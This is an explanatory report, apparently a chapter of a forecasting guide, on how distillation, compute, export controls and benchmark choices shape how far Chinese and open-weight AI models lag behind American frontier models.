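Ho thinks the third way, distillation, helps a poorer lab most. Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal these probabilities, so rivals use the text alone. They send the model many prompts, collect its answers, filter out the bad ones and train their own model to produce the rest. They can also have the stronger model grade their own model's answers.

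Distillation saves compute because a model trained by reinforcement learning has to attempt a problem many times to find what works. American companies now use more than half of their computing for such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A rival that distils their models gets the successful solutions without running the failed attempts.

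DeepSeek showed how well this works by generating about 800,000 examples with its R1 model and using them to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the scores Ho reports on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
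| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

At roughly 5,000 tokens each, the examples total 4 billion tokens. One pass over them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a five-thousandth of what R1 took. This excludes the compute Alibaba had already used to train the original Qwen model and the compute used to train the teacher.

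The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better on GPQA than the 25% it would get by guessing. The amount of compute that distillation saves therefore depends on the test. Ho estimates that it cuts the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and at least a hundred on MATH.

#### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, goes through the details in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*:

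| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Wildeford and Bearman write in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at about the same time. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected over 180 million messages in five months. It attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and said that Xiaomi had harvested its customers' coding sessions.

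The Chinese government has rejected the charge of malicious distillation. Its embassy called accusations against Moonshot, which also concerned the use of restricted American chips, "entirely unfounded" (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress comes from distillation. Commentators at Fudan University (2026) read a US government memo on distillation as an attempt to keep frontier AI access and competition aligned with American interests.

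The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company has an interest in the outcome. It argues that America could secure a lead of 12–24 months by stopping distillation and closing loopholes in its chip export rules, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Still, at least one Chinese company, ByteDance, treats distillation as a temptation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to reports relayed by AI Under Heaven, ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, and Zhang thought that copying Claude would narrow the gap but make it hard to overtake Claude.

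#### How much compute it saves

Ho guesses that distillation lets a lab get close to the leader in broad ability, rather than on a single test, with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. One of his examples is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of the method, so he treats the factor of six as an upper limit on what distillation saved. He also considers the "mini" models, which OpenAI distilled from larger ones. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks.

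According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates from past trends that America's 16-fold advantage in compute should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces that lead by 6.5 months. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, halving it has the same effect as multiplying the follower's compute by 4, the square root of 16. That fits Ho's "several times", but the two estimates aren't independent, because both rely on DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

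Some researchers think these numbers are too high. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from frontier models are a good starting point for teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main reason for Chinese progress. From Anthropic's evidence, Lambert thinks the effects varied widely between labs. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150–400 billion tokens, enough to improve their post-training meaningfully, but thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, thus seems to have taken the least from Claude, though it may have used accounts that Anthropic didn't find or relied on other companies' models.

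The disagreement may soon become easier to settle, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. Chinese models should start to fall further behind if distillation shortens their lag by six months, but little will change if Beren is right. However, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but it would be hard to tell whether the chip rules or the limits on distillation had caused the increase.

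#### Where it stops working

Distillation gets harder as the student gets smaller. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Distilled models also tend to do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse on other tasks, especially those that require recalling a lot of facts. Lambert says researchers have often seen that adding a teacher's outputs to the training data makes the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

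A lab that distils still has to do its own reinforcement learning, because a model learns from its own attempts in this training and another model's attempts can't replace them. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. American labs now put more than half of their computing into such training, so distillation can probably save a rival only part of the compute it needs.

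Zhang's worry that a lab can't overtake one it copies is plausible but not a strict rule. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus model, and he attributes much of this to Sonnet's training on Opus outputs. A student model can outperform its teacher if its developers select good answers and then add their own training. Lambert considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that Chinese labs will pass the American frontier this way.

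Leading labs can also keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. This reduces their revenue, but weaker measures don't fully prevent copying. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies. It also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. Coding ability is especially hard to protect because an agent that edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer reveals each action, even if its reasoning is hidden.

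### Why publications aren't enough for a forecast

A rival with access to a model can distil it without knowing how its developer made it, so a forecast based only on published information can be wrong about which of two labs rivals will match first. Suppose one lab publishes its full method but keeps its model private, while another publishes nothing but sells access to its model. Rivals may well match the second lab sooner on skills that a model learns in post-training, although a forecaster who counts disclosed details would expect the opposite.

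Distillation can start when outsiders first get access to the model. A forecaster therefore needs to know the date of first access, whether users could see the model's reasoning, and which of its skills show in its outputs.

Even a lab that blocks every rival's access to its model can't fully control how the model's capabilities spread. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distil from that developer's model instead. Many Chinese models have open weights, so this doesn't require fraudulent accounts. American companies can benefit too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its Inkling model.

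### Rich labs that trailed

Having the most chips does not guarantee having the best model. Second Thoughts counts five companies that could spend billions of dollars on a frontier model and argues that, as of spring 2026, three of them had achieved little.

- Meta had never produced a leading general-purpose model. Second Thoughts blames dysfunction and frequent changes of leadership.
- xAI built its Colossus 1 data center in record time. According to Epoch AI, it became the world's largest in September 2024, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and doubled in size within six months. But xAI kept losing important staff and couldn't make full use of the site, so it handed it over to Anthropic.
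- Google invented much of the technology and had almost as many AI chips as Microsoft and Amazon combined. It did better than Meta and xAI but couldn't keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. In one informal survey, fewer than 1% of respondents preferred its Gemini model for coding.

Google is the most informative case. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put its share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, compared with 5–10% for OpenAI, though Google doesn't use all of its share for AI. Google also had plenty of talent and more data than almost anyone. OpenAI still took the lead, so a lab can evidently overcome a two- or threefold disadvantage in compute if it is better focused. Second Thoughts also describes a feedback loop in which early success attracts customers, money and good researchers, which lead to more success. OpenAI benefited from this loop but lost much of its lead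 in 2025, when it spread its attention over video, devices, advertising and a social network.

These cases are consistent with Ho, because the labs that overtook Google also had billions of dollars' worth of compute. The rich labs that fell behind also stayed close. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Google and Meta, as well as OpenAI, were ahead of the best Chinese model on a widely used index. Enough compute seems to keep even a badly run lab near the frontier, which a well-run lab with a tenth as much has trouble reaching.

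A tenfold gap in compute may, however, matter much less when forecasting one skill than when forecasting general ability. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In ChinaTalk's view, coding is also where Chinese labs have learned most from American models. But a joint American and British assessment found K3 well behind the newest American models in cybersecurity.

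### How large the American advantage is

The 16-fold figure is uncertain, mostly because nobody knows how much compute China has. In April 2026, two writers at ChinaTalk estimated it independently. One counted chips that China had bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad. The other inferred the total from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on peak speed.

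The agreement is less reassuring because the second estimate depends heavily on how many chips are in use. ChinaTalk calculated that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of its chips are working at any given time. It considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. IFP's more recent figure is 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. About 65% of the 2027 total would be American-designed chips, and 2.8 million would be rented abroad.

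National totals are also a poor guide to what one lab can do. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, America has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, a ratio of five rather than 16. Both countries divide their chips among many companies, and AI Futures Project estimated DeepSeek's share of the world's compute at barely 1%. If China put two-thirds of a 15% share into one project, it would match the upper estimate for OpenAI's compute. A forecast for a single rival should use that rival's own compute and account for the chance that its government will give it other companies' chips.

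#### Horinger

The best recent evidence about a single Chinese site is Epoch AI's November 2026 report on Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred the electrical power from that. It then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts the estimate at roughly 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

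Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Horinger reached that size in August 2026. A Google site in Nebraska, then the largest in the world, had reached 80,000 almost exactly two years earlier. Horinger is thus about two years behind the American frontier in size, though the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Colossus 2, already about 14 times as large as Horinger, will also have grown by then.

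Horinger may be even less useful for training than this suggests. Huawei rates the 910C at 76% of an H100, but ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* ranks it slightly below the H20 for training, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented. DeepSeek seems to have reached a similar conclusion. It plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to use them to serve customers and has no current plans to train models on them.

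#### Export controls

China has enough electricity for more data centers, but not enough advanced chips. American rules restrict both the chips and the equipment to make them, and memory is now Huawei's main bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-speed memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two advantages gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

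China's supply will therefore depend for some years on what America lets it buy or rent. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, attributes the decision partly to a mistaken belief that Huawei was catching up. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, and IFP estimated that with enough H200s, Chinese labs could build supercomputers comparable to the best American ones at about 50% higher cost. Sales require a licence, and later rules on renting chips tighten access, so a single policy decision could sharply widen or narrow the compute gap.

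Lennart Heim, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. A country short of chips can still gather enough to train one good model, but that leaves fewer for experiments, other labs and customers. A successful Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed. For the same reason, a forecaster who only checks whether a rival has enough compute for the final run will tend to predict too short a lag.

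## How observed lags are measured

A forecaster can check an estimate built from chips, budgets and efficiency rates against how long followers have taken in the past. Most published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, since outsiders can test both. In 2026, measured lags ranged from about two months to about ten. Estimates for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, included both two months and eight, because analysts used different tests and different definitions of catching up.

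### Timing the first model past each score

The most direct method takes a benchmark and sets a series of threshold scores, usually 5 percentage points apart. Each threshold then gives one lag:

1. Start a clock on the day the first closed model to reach the threshold comes out.
2. Stop it on the day the first open-weight model to reach the same threshold comes out.

For example, when OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 were each the first of their kind to pass a threshold, the lag is the 4.3 months between their releases. If the same pair sets the lag for several thresholds on one benchmark, only one of those thresholds counts.

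The method works only if all the important models have been tested, and often they haven't. If the first model to pass a threshold was never tested, the measured lag starts or ends on the wrong date. Analysts who applied the method to 17 benchmarks in 2026 therefore excluded any threshold where a missing model would probably have changed the result. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to make these judgments and overruled it in some cases, always to include a data point it had excluded.

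That left about 110 lags. Open-weight models were 4–6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8–10 months behind on the eight with private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The early figures are less reliable because many of the older scores came from the developers themselves.

The same method works on an index that combines several benchmarks, such as the one published by the company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used that index to match each of the 23 open-weight models that had set a new open record with the first proprietary model that scored at least as high. The gap was smallest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 2.2 months behind when it came out in April 2026, and largest for DeepSeek-V3, which was 9.8 months behind in December 2024. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months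 behind in June 2026.

### The horizontal gap on the ECI

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When a chart plots the best score so far over time, with one line for all models and another for open-weight models, the vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points and the horizontal distance is the lag in months.

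In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many months open models lagged behind closed ones, averaging over every score both groups had reached since January 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, though Epoch's headline figure was three months. The average difference in score at any given time was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

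Epoch AI used a different procedure for January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The day's lag is the time since that date.

Epoch AI tested whether one model was significantly better than another by recalculating the index many times, each time with a new random sample of the benchmark scores. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag under this lenient rule was four months. It would have been six months if the open-weight model had to score higher than the leader on the original index. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

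Epoch AI describes the new lag as slightly larger than the old one, but the evidence for an increase is weak. Four months is well within the earlier interval, and the two averages measure different things. The first gives equal weight to each score and the second to each day, so a long wait for the next open-weight model counts for more in the second.

### CAISI's item response model

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrowed its method from educational testing. Item response theory treats the results of an exam as evidence about both the students and the questions. In CAISI's version, each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

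p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty solves it 73% of the time, and a model two units above solves it 88% of the time. CAISI chooses the ability and difficulty values that best fit the actual results. Because it also estimates difficulty, it can compare models tested on partly different sets of tasks.

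CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's, so it should solve a task 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time.

The last step converts the models' abilities into a lag in months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes plotting ability by date and fitting one straight line for America and one for China, using only models since o1 that were more able than any earlier model from the same country. The horizontal distance between the lines is one measure of the lag. CAISI also measures it from the American model closest in ability to the Chinese model being assessed. For V4 Pro, the closest model was GPT-5, and both approaches gave a lag of about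 eight months.

Fitting a line makes the result less sensitive to a single lucky score or an unusually large jump. But it assumes steady progress, so it can miss a recent change in speed. If the two lines have different slopes, the lag depends on the measurement date.

### Why V4 Pro was both two and eight months behind

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were released about two months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested V4 Pro's hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers both short tasks and long simulated attacks on company networks.

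| Tests | Closest closed model | V4 Pro's lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 7 months or more |
| CAISI, five subject areas | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The choice of tests accounts for much of this. In CAISI's own results, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on a test of scientific reasoning. It trailed Opus by 14 to 17 percentage points on three others, which covered hacking, translating programs into another programming language, and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro could therefore look better or worse than Opus 4.6 depending on which of these tests were included.

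CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it can't have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look bad. But it still had to decide how much each test should count. It weighted its five subject areas equally and ran V4 Pro on only one test of abstract reasoning, ARC-AGI-2, so that test had about as much influence as all the mathematics tests combined.

Two months later, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which had come out about six months before it. Part of China's apparent two-month gain may come from a change of tests, because CAISI had stopped using ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had been far behind. On the tests both models had taken, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro, except on one hacking test where GLM-5.2 did better.

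CAISI's method has other weaknesses. A single ability score hides the difference between a model that is mediocre at everything and one that is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking. Outsiders can't check PortBench, CAISI's own program-translation test, because it is private. Some of CAISI's scores also differ from other evaluators' because of its settings or its way of averaging. For example, it scored Opus 4.6 at 63% on ARC-AGI-2, while the official figure is about 69%. Comparing a CAISI score for one model with an official score for another could therefore change the measured lag by months.

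Still, CAISI's figure is probably a better guide than DeepSeek's to V4 Pro's general ability. CAISI tested all the models under similar conditions, and two of its tests used questions that developers were unlikely to have seen.

### Public and private tests

Shah objects that developers tune their models for benchmarks and that test questions leak into the training data. This objection applies mainly to tests with public questions. If tuning and leakage help followers more than leaders, these tests will make followers seem closer to leaders than they are. Epoch AI gives this as one reason why its estimate of four months may be too low.

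The 17-benchmark comparison fits this explanation but can't prove it. All three of its reasoning benchmarks were private, so a weakness in reasoning would also show up as a difference between private and public tests. Large closed labs may also have more varied training data and more feedback from business customers, which would help them with unfamiliar questions of any kind. In that case, the lag on real work could be even longer than on private tests.

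Some errors mainly affect private tests and make the gap look too large. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese open-weight models through hosting companies that promise not to store the data. A faulty setup at the host may slightly lower a model's scores. OpenAI also had access to some questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised its models' scores.

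CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. V4 Pro was still eight months behind, so bad hosting can't be the main reason for the lag. Other details of the test setup can still affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower when CAISI tested it without the prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics.

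### Dates and lucky scores

The choice of dates can change a measured lag as much as the choice of tests. Epoch AI's data give two dates for OpenAI's o3: its announcement on December 20, 2024, and its release to customers on April 16, 2025. The lag of a follower that matched o3 is almost four months longer if measured from the announcement. Epoch AI also notes that closed labs sometimes withhold their best models, which makes the measured lag shorter than the true one.

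Random error in test scores can make the gap look larger. Suppose five closed models and one open-weight model all have a true ability of 69% on a test, and each score has a random error of about 2 points. Each model has a 31% chance of scoring 70% or more, but there is an 84% chance that at least one of the five closed models will. The closed group would usually pass the threshold first, even though all six models are equally good. Evaluators tend to test more closed models, so measuring the gap by threshold crossing probably exaggerates it somewhat.

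### Later measurements

AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The model did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. CAISI, using partly different tests, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

In a longer test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the long test weaker evidence because it has few tests of this kind, and because a model may fail through lack of either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

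More recent figures appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, 6–7 months behind the closed frontier. In September, a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture showed a lag of about seven months. The latest figure, from December, is Raschka's 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

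| Measurement | Models covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | Open-weight, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3–3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, ECI | Open-weight, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| Thresholds on 9 public benchmarks | Open-weight, 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Thresholds on 8 private benchmarks | Open-weight, 2026 | 8–10 months |
| CAISI, five subject areas | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
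| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, four subject areas | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI, hacking | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | Open-weight, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 months |

Analysts disagree on whether the gap is growing. It has grown since January 2025 on the 17 benchmarks and shrunk since December 2024 on the Artificial Analysis index. These trends use different tests and different starting points. DeepSeek-V3, released on December 26, 2024, was far behind the frontier, and R1, released 25 days later, was much closer. A trend that starts from V3 will therefore tend to show China catching up, while one that starts from R1 will tend to show it falling behind. For hacking, AISI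 found that the gap had narrowed from the 6–10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

### Why 8 points can mean four months

Since 2024 the leading ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year. At that rate an 8-point gap should take 6.4 months to cross, but Epoch AI measured a lag of four. (Epoch AI's own figure for the period since September 2024 is 14 points a year, which would make it almost seven months.)

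One possible reason is that the frontier advances in jumps. Suppose the leader gains 5 points every four months, on January 1, May 1 and September 1, and a follower reaches each new level exactly six months after the leader did. The leader had 100 points in January, 105 in May and 110 in September. The rest of the year looks like this:

| Date | Leader | Follower | Gap | Gap at 15 points a year | Time since the leader was last at the follower's level |
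|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | 110 | 100 | 10 points | 8 months | 4 months |
| October 31 | 110 | 100 | 10 points | 8 months | 6 months |
| November 1 | 110 | 105 | 5 points | 4 months | 2 months |
| December 31 | 110 | 105 | 5 points | 4 months | 4 months |

Over these four months the gap averages 7.5 points, which equals six months of progress at 15 points a year. Epoch AI's method measures the lag shown in the last column, which averages only four months. When the leader jumps, the gap in points doubles immediately, while the lag in time grows by only one day. Epoch AI counts from the last day the leader spent at the follower's level rather than the first, which on average shortens the lag by half the time between jumps, here two months.

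In this example, jumps explain the whole difference. In Epoch AI's data, the lenient rule for catching up matters more than jumps do. With the strict rule, the lag is six months, close to the expected 6.4, and that calculation also includes the effect of jumps.

The choice of rule can change the measured lag considerably, as it does for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. K2.6 has an ECI of 151.6, above GPT-5's 150 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on November 18, 2025. By the strict rule, K2.6 was 6.3 months behind on May 28, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.2, only 2.6 points more than K2.6, and the uncertainty in K2.6's score is larger than that. If the two count as equal, the lag is measured from February 5, 2026, when the next leading models came out, and is only 3.7 months.

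Neither rule is wrong, but under the strict one a follower can count as behind because of a difference that may be noise, while under the lenient one it can count as level when it is probably a little worse. The lenient rule also allows a larger gap as the scores become less certain. A forecaster converting points into months should use the strict figure, or at least not combine 8 points with four months to conclude that the frontier moves at 24 points a year.

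### Why a past lag is not yet a forecast

All these figures are backward-looking lags. They measure how long ago the leaders first reached, or last stood at, the follower's current level. A forecast needs the forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level.

Once a gap has closed, its backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal but apply to different dates. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 are the forward-looking lag for September 2024, when o1-preview was released, and the backward-looking lag for January 2025, when R1 was released. Nobody could have measured the forward-looking lag in September 2024, because R1 didn't exist yet.

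Recent gaps that have already closed are the ones that closed quickly, so averaging them tends to underestimate the forward-looking lag. Suppose closed models pass five thresholds on January 1, and by June 1 open-weight models have passed two of them, after three and four months. Those two gaps average 3.5 months. The other three have already lasted five months, so the average for all five will be at least 4.4 months, and possibly much more. Dating each lag by the follower's release, as the 17-benchmark comparison did, avoids this bias when comparing past years, but it doesn't show how long the remaining gaps will last.

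Measuring lag by benchmark thresholds can also overstate how far a new model is behind. When an open-weight model passes several thresholds at once, closed models may have passed some of them long ago. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was less than ten months behind the frontier in January 2026, but it closed a gap of about ten months on one benchmark because no earlier open-weight model had done so.

The backward-looking lag depends on how fast the leader improved from the follower's level to its own, while the forward-looking lag depends on how fast the follower will make the same improvement. If the follower is 8 points behind and the leader gained those points at a rate of 15 a year, the backward-looking lag is 6.4 months. The follower will need 9.6 months to gain them if it improves by 10 points a year, or 4.8 months if it improves by 20.

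The distinction matters most after a large jump in capability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its measured lag of 4–7 months can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat these advances, because it compares open-weight models with models from before the jump.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. K3 had therefore caught up with the first model to complete the attack, if one completion is enough, but it had not matched the leaders' average.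 The assessment gives no lag in months, and its overall hacking score for K3 comes from only one benchmark.

### From groups of labs to one rival

Comparisons of open-weight models with closed ones, or of China with America, use the best model from each group. At any given time the leading open-weight model may come from Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek. The group's lag is therefore no longer than that of any single member, and usually shorter. By Raschka's count, Amazon Ergo was almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A forecast of Amazon's next model based on the best open-weight model's lag would probably have been too optimistic.

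Measuring the lag against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google causes the opposite error, overstating how long a rival needs to match one particular model. That rival doesn't have to keep up with every new leader from those labs. It may also be a closed lab, and well-funded closed labs tend to follow each other much faster.

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, reports that the lead changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median model held the lead for about seven weeks.

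Seven weeks is too short an estimate for most forecasts about a named competitor. It measures the time until any model does better, so the fastest of several labs ends each lead. Sometimes that lab is the leader itself, as when OpenAI followed its own o1-mini with o1. When leads are only a point or two, a change of leader can also be mostly measurement error. And a lab that takes the lead after seven weeks must have begun its model long before the previous leader's came out, so the figure is very weak evidence of how long a lab takes to react to a publication.

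Meta's return to the frontier gives a rough idea of the lag for one well-funded rival. Its closed model Muse Spark came out on April 8, 2026, with an ECI of 155.1. That was more than GPT-5.2 Pro scored in December but slightly less than Claude Opus 4.6 scored on February 5, so Meta was two months behind by the strict rule. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out 12 days after Muse Spark and was five months behind by the same rule. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the true difference between the two labs' lags could be much smaller or larger.

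All of these methods measure matching rather than replication. The two-month lag is how far Meta's product was behind, not how long Meta would have needed to copy GPT-5.2 Pro from whatever OpenAI had published.

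## Combining the parts into a forecast

A forecaster can estimate a replication lag by adding up the time a rival needs for each stage, or by looking at how long similar past cases took, which forecasters call using a comparison class. Adding up stages uses what is known about this particular rival, such as how many chips it has, but the forecaster can easily miss a stage or count a saving twice. The times from past cases include every delay that happened, though no past rival was in quite the same position.

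### Adding up the stages

Suppose Lab A publishes a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Lab B wants to match it but can put only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP into one run, and its compute budget isn't growing. It therefore has to wait until better methods have cut the compute it needs to a tenth. The run then takes three months and post-training another month and a half. Lab B reconstructs the recipe during the wait, so reconstruction adds time only if it takes longer than the wait.

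The wait depends on the catch-up efficiency gain. With the formula from the chapter on falling compute requirements, the totals are:

| Yearly gain | Gap to close by waiting | Wait | Run and post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×, plus a threefold saving from distillation | 3.3-fold | 13.2 months | 4.5 months | 17.7 months |
| 20× | 10-fold | 9.2 months | 4.5 months | 13.7 months |
| 60× | 10-fold | 6.7 months | 4.5 months | 11.2 months |

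Only the first row has a separate saving from distillation, because the 3× rate covers only pre-training up to 2023 and so leaves distillation out. The threefold saving is a cautious reading of Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold. Without that saving, the total at the 3× rate would be almost 30 months.

The two higher rates already include distillation, because some developers of the models behind them probably used it. Taking off another factor of three for distillation would count it twice and shorten the totals to 9.3 months at 20× and 8.0 months at 60×. Both are closer to the lags analysts have measured, so the mistake is hard to notice.

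### Looking at comparable cases

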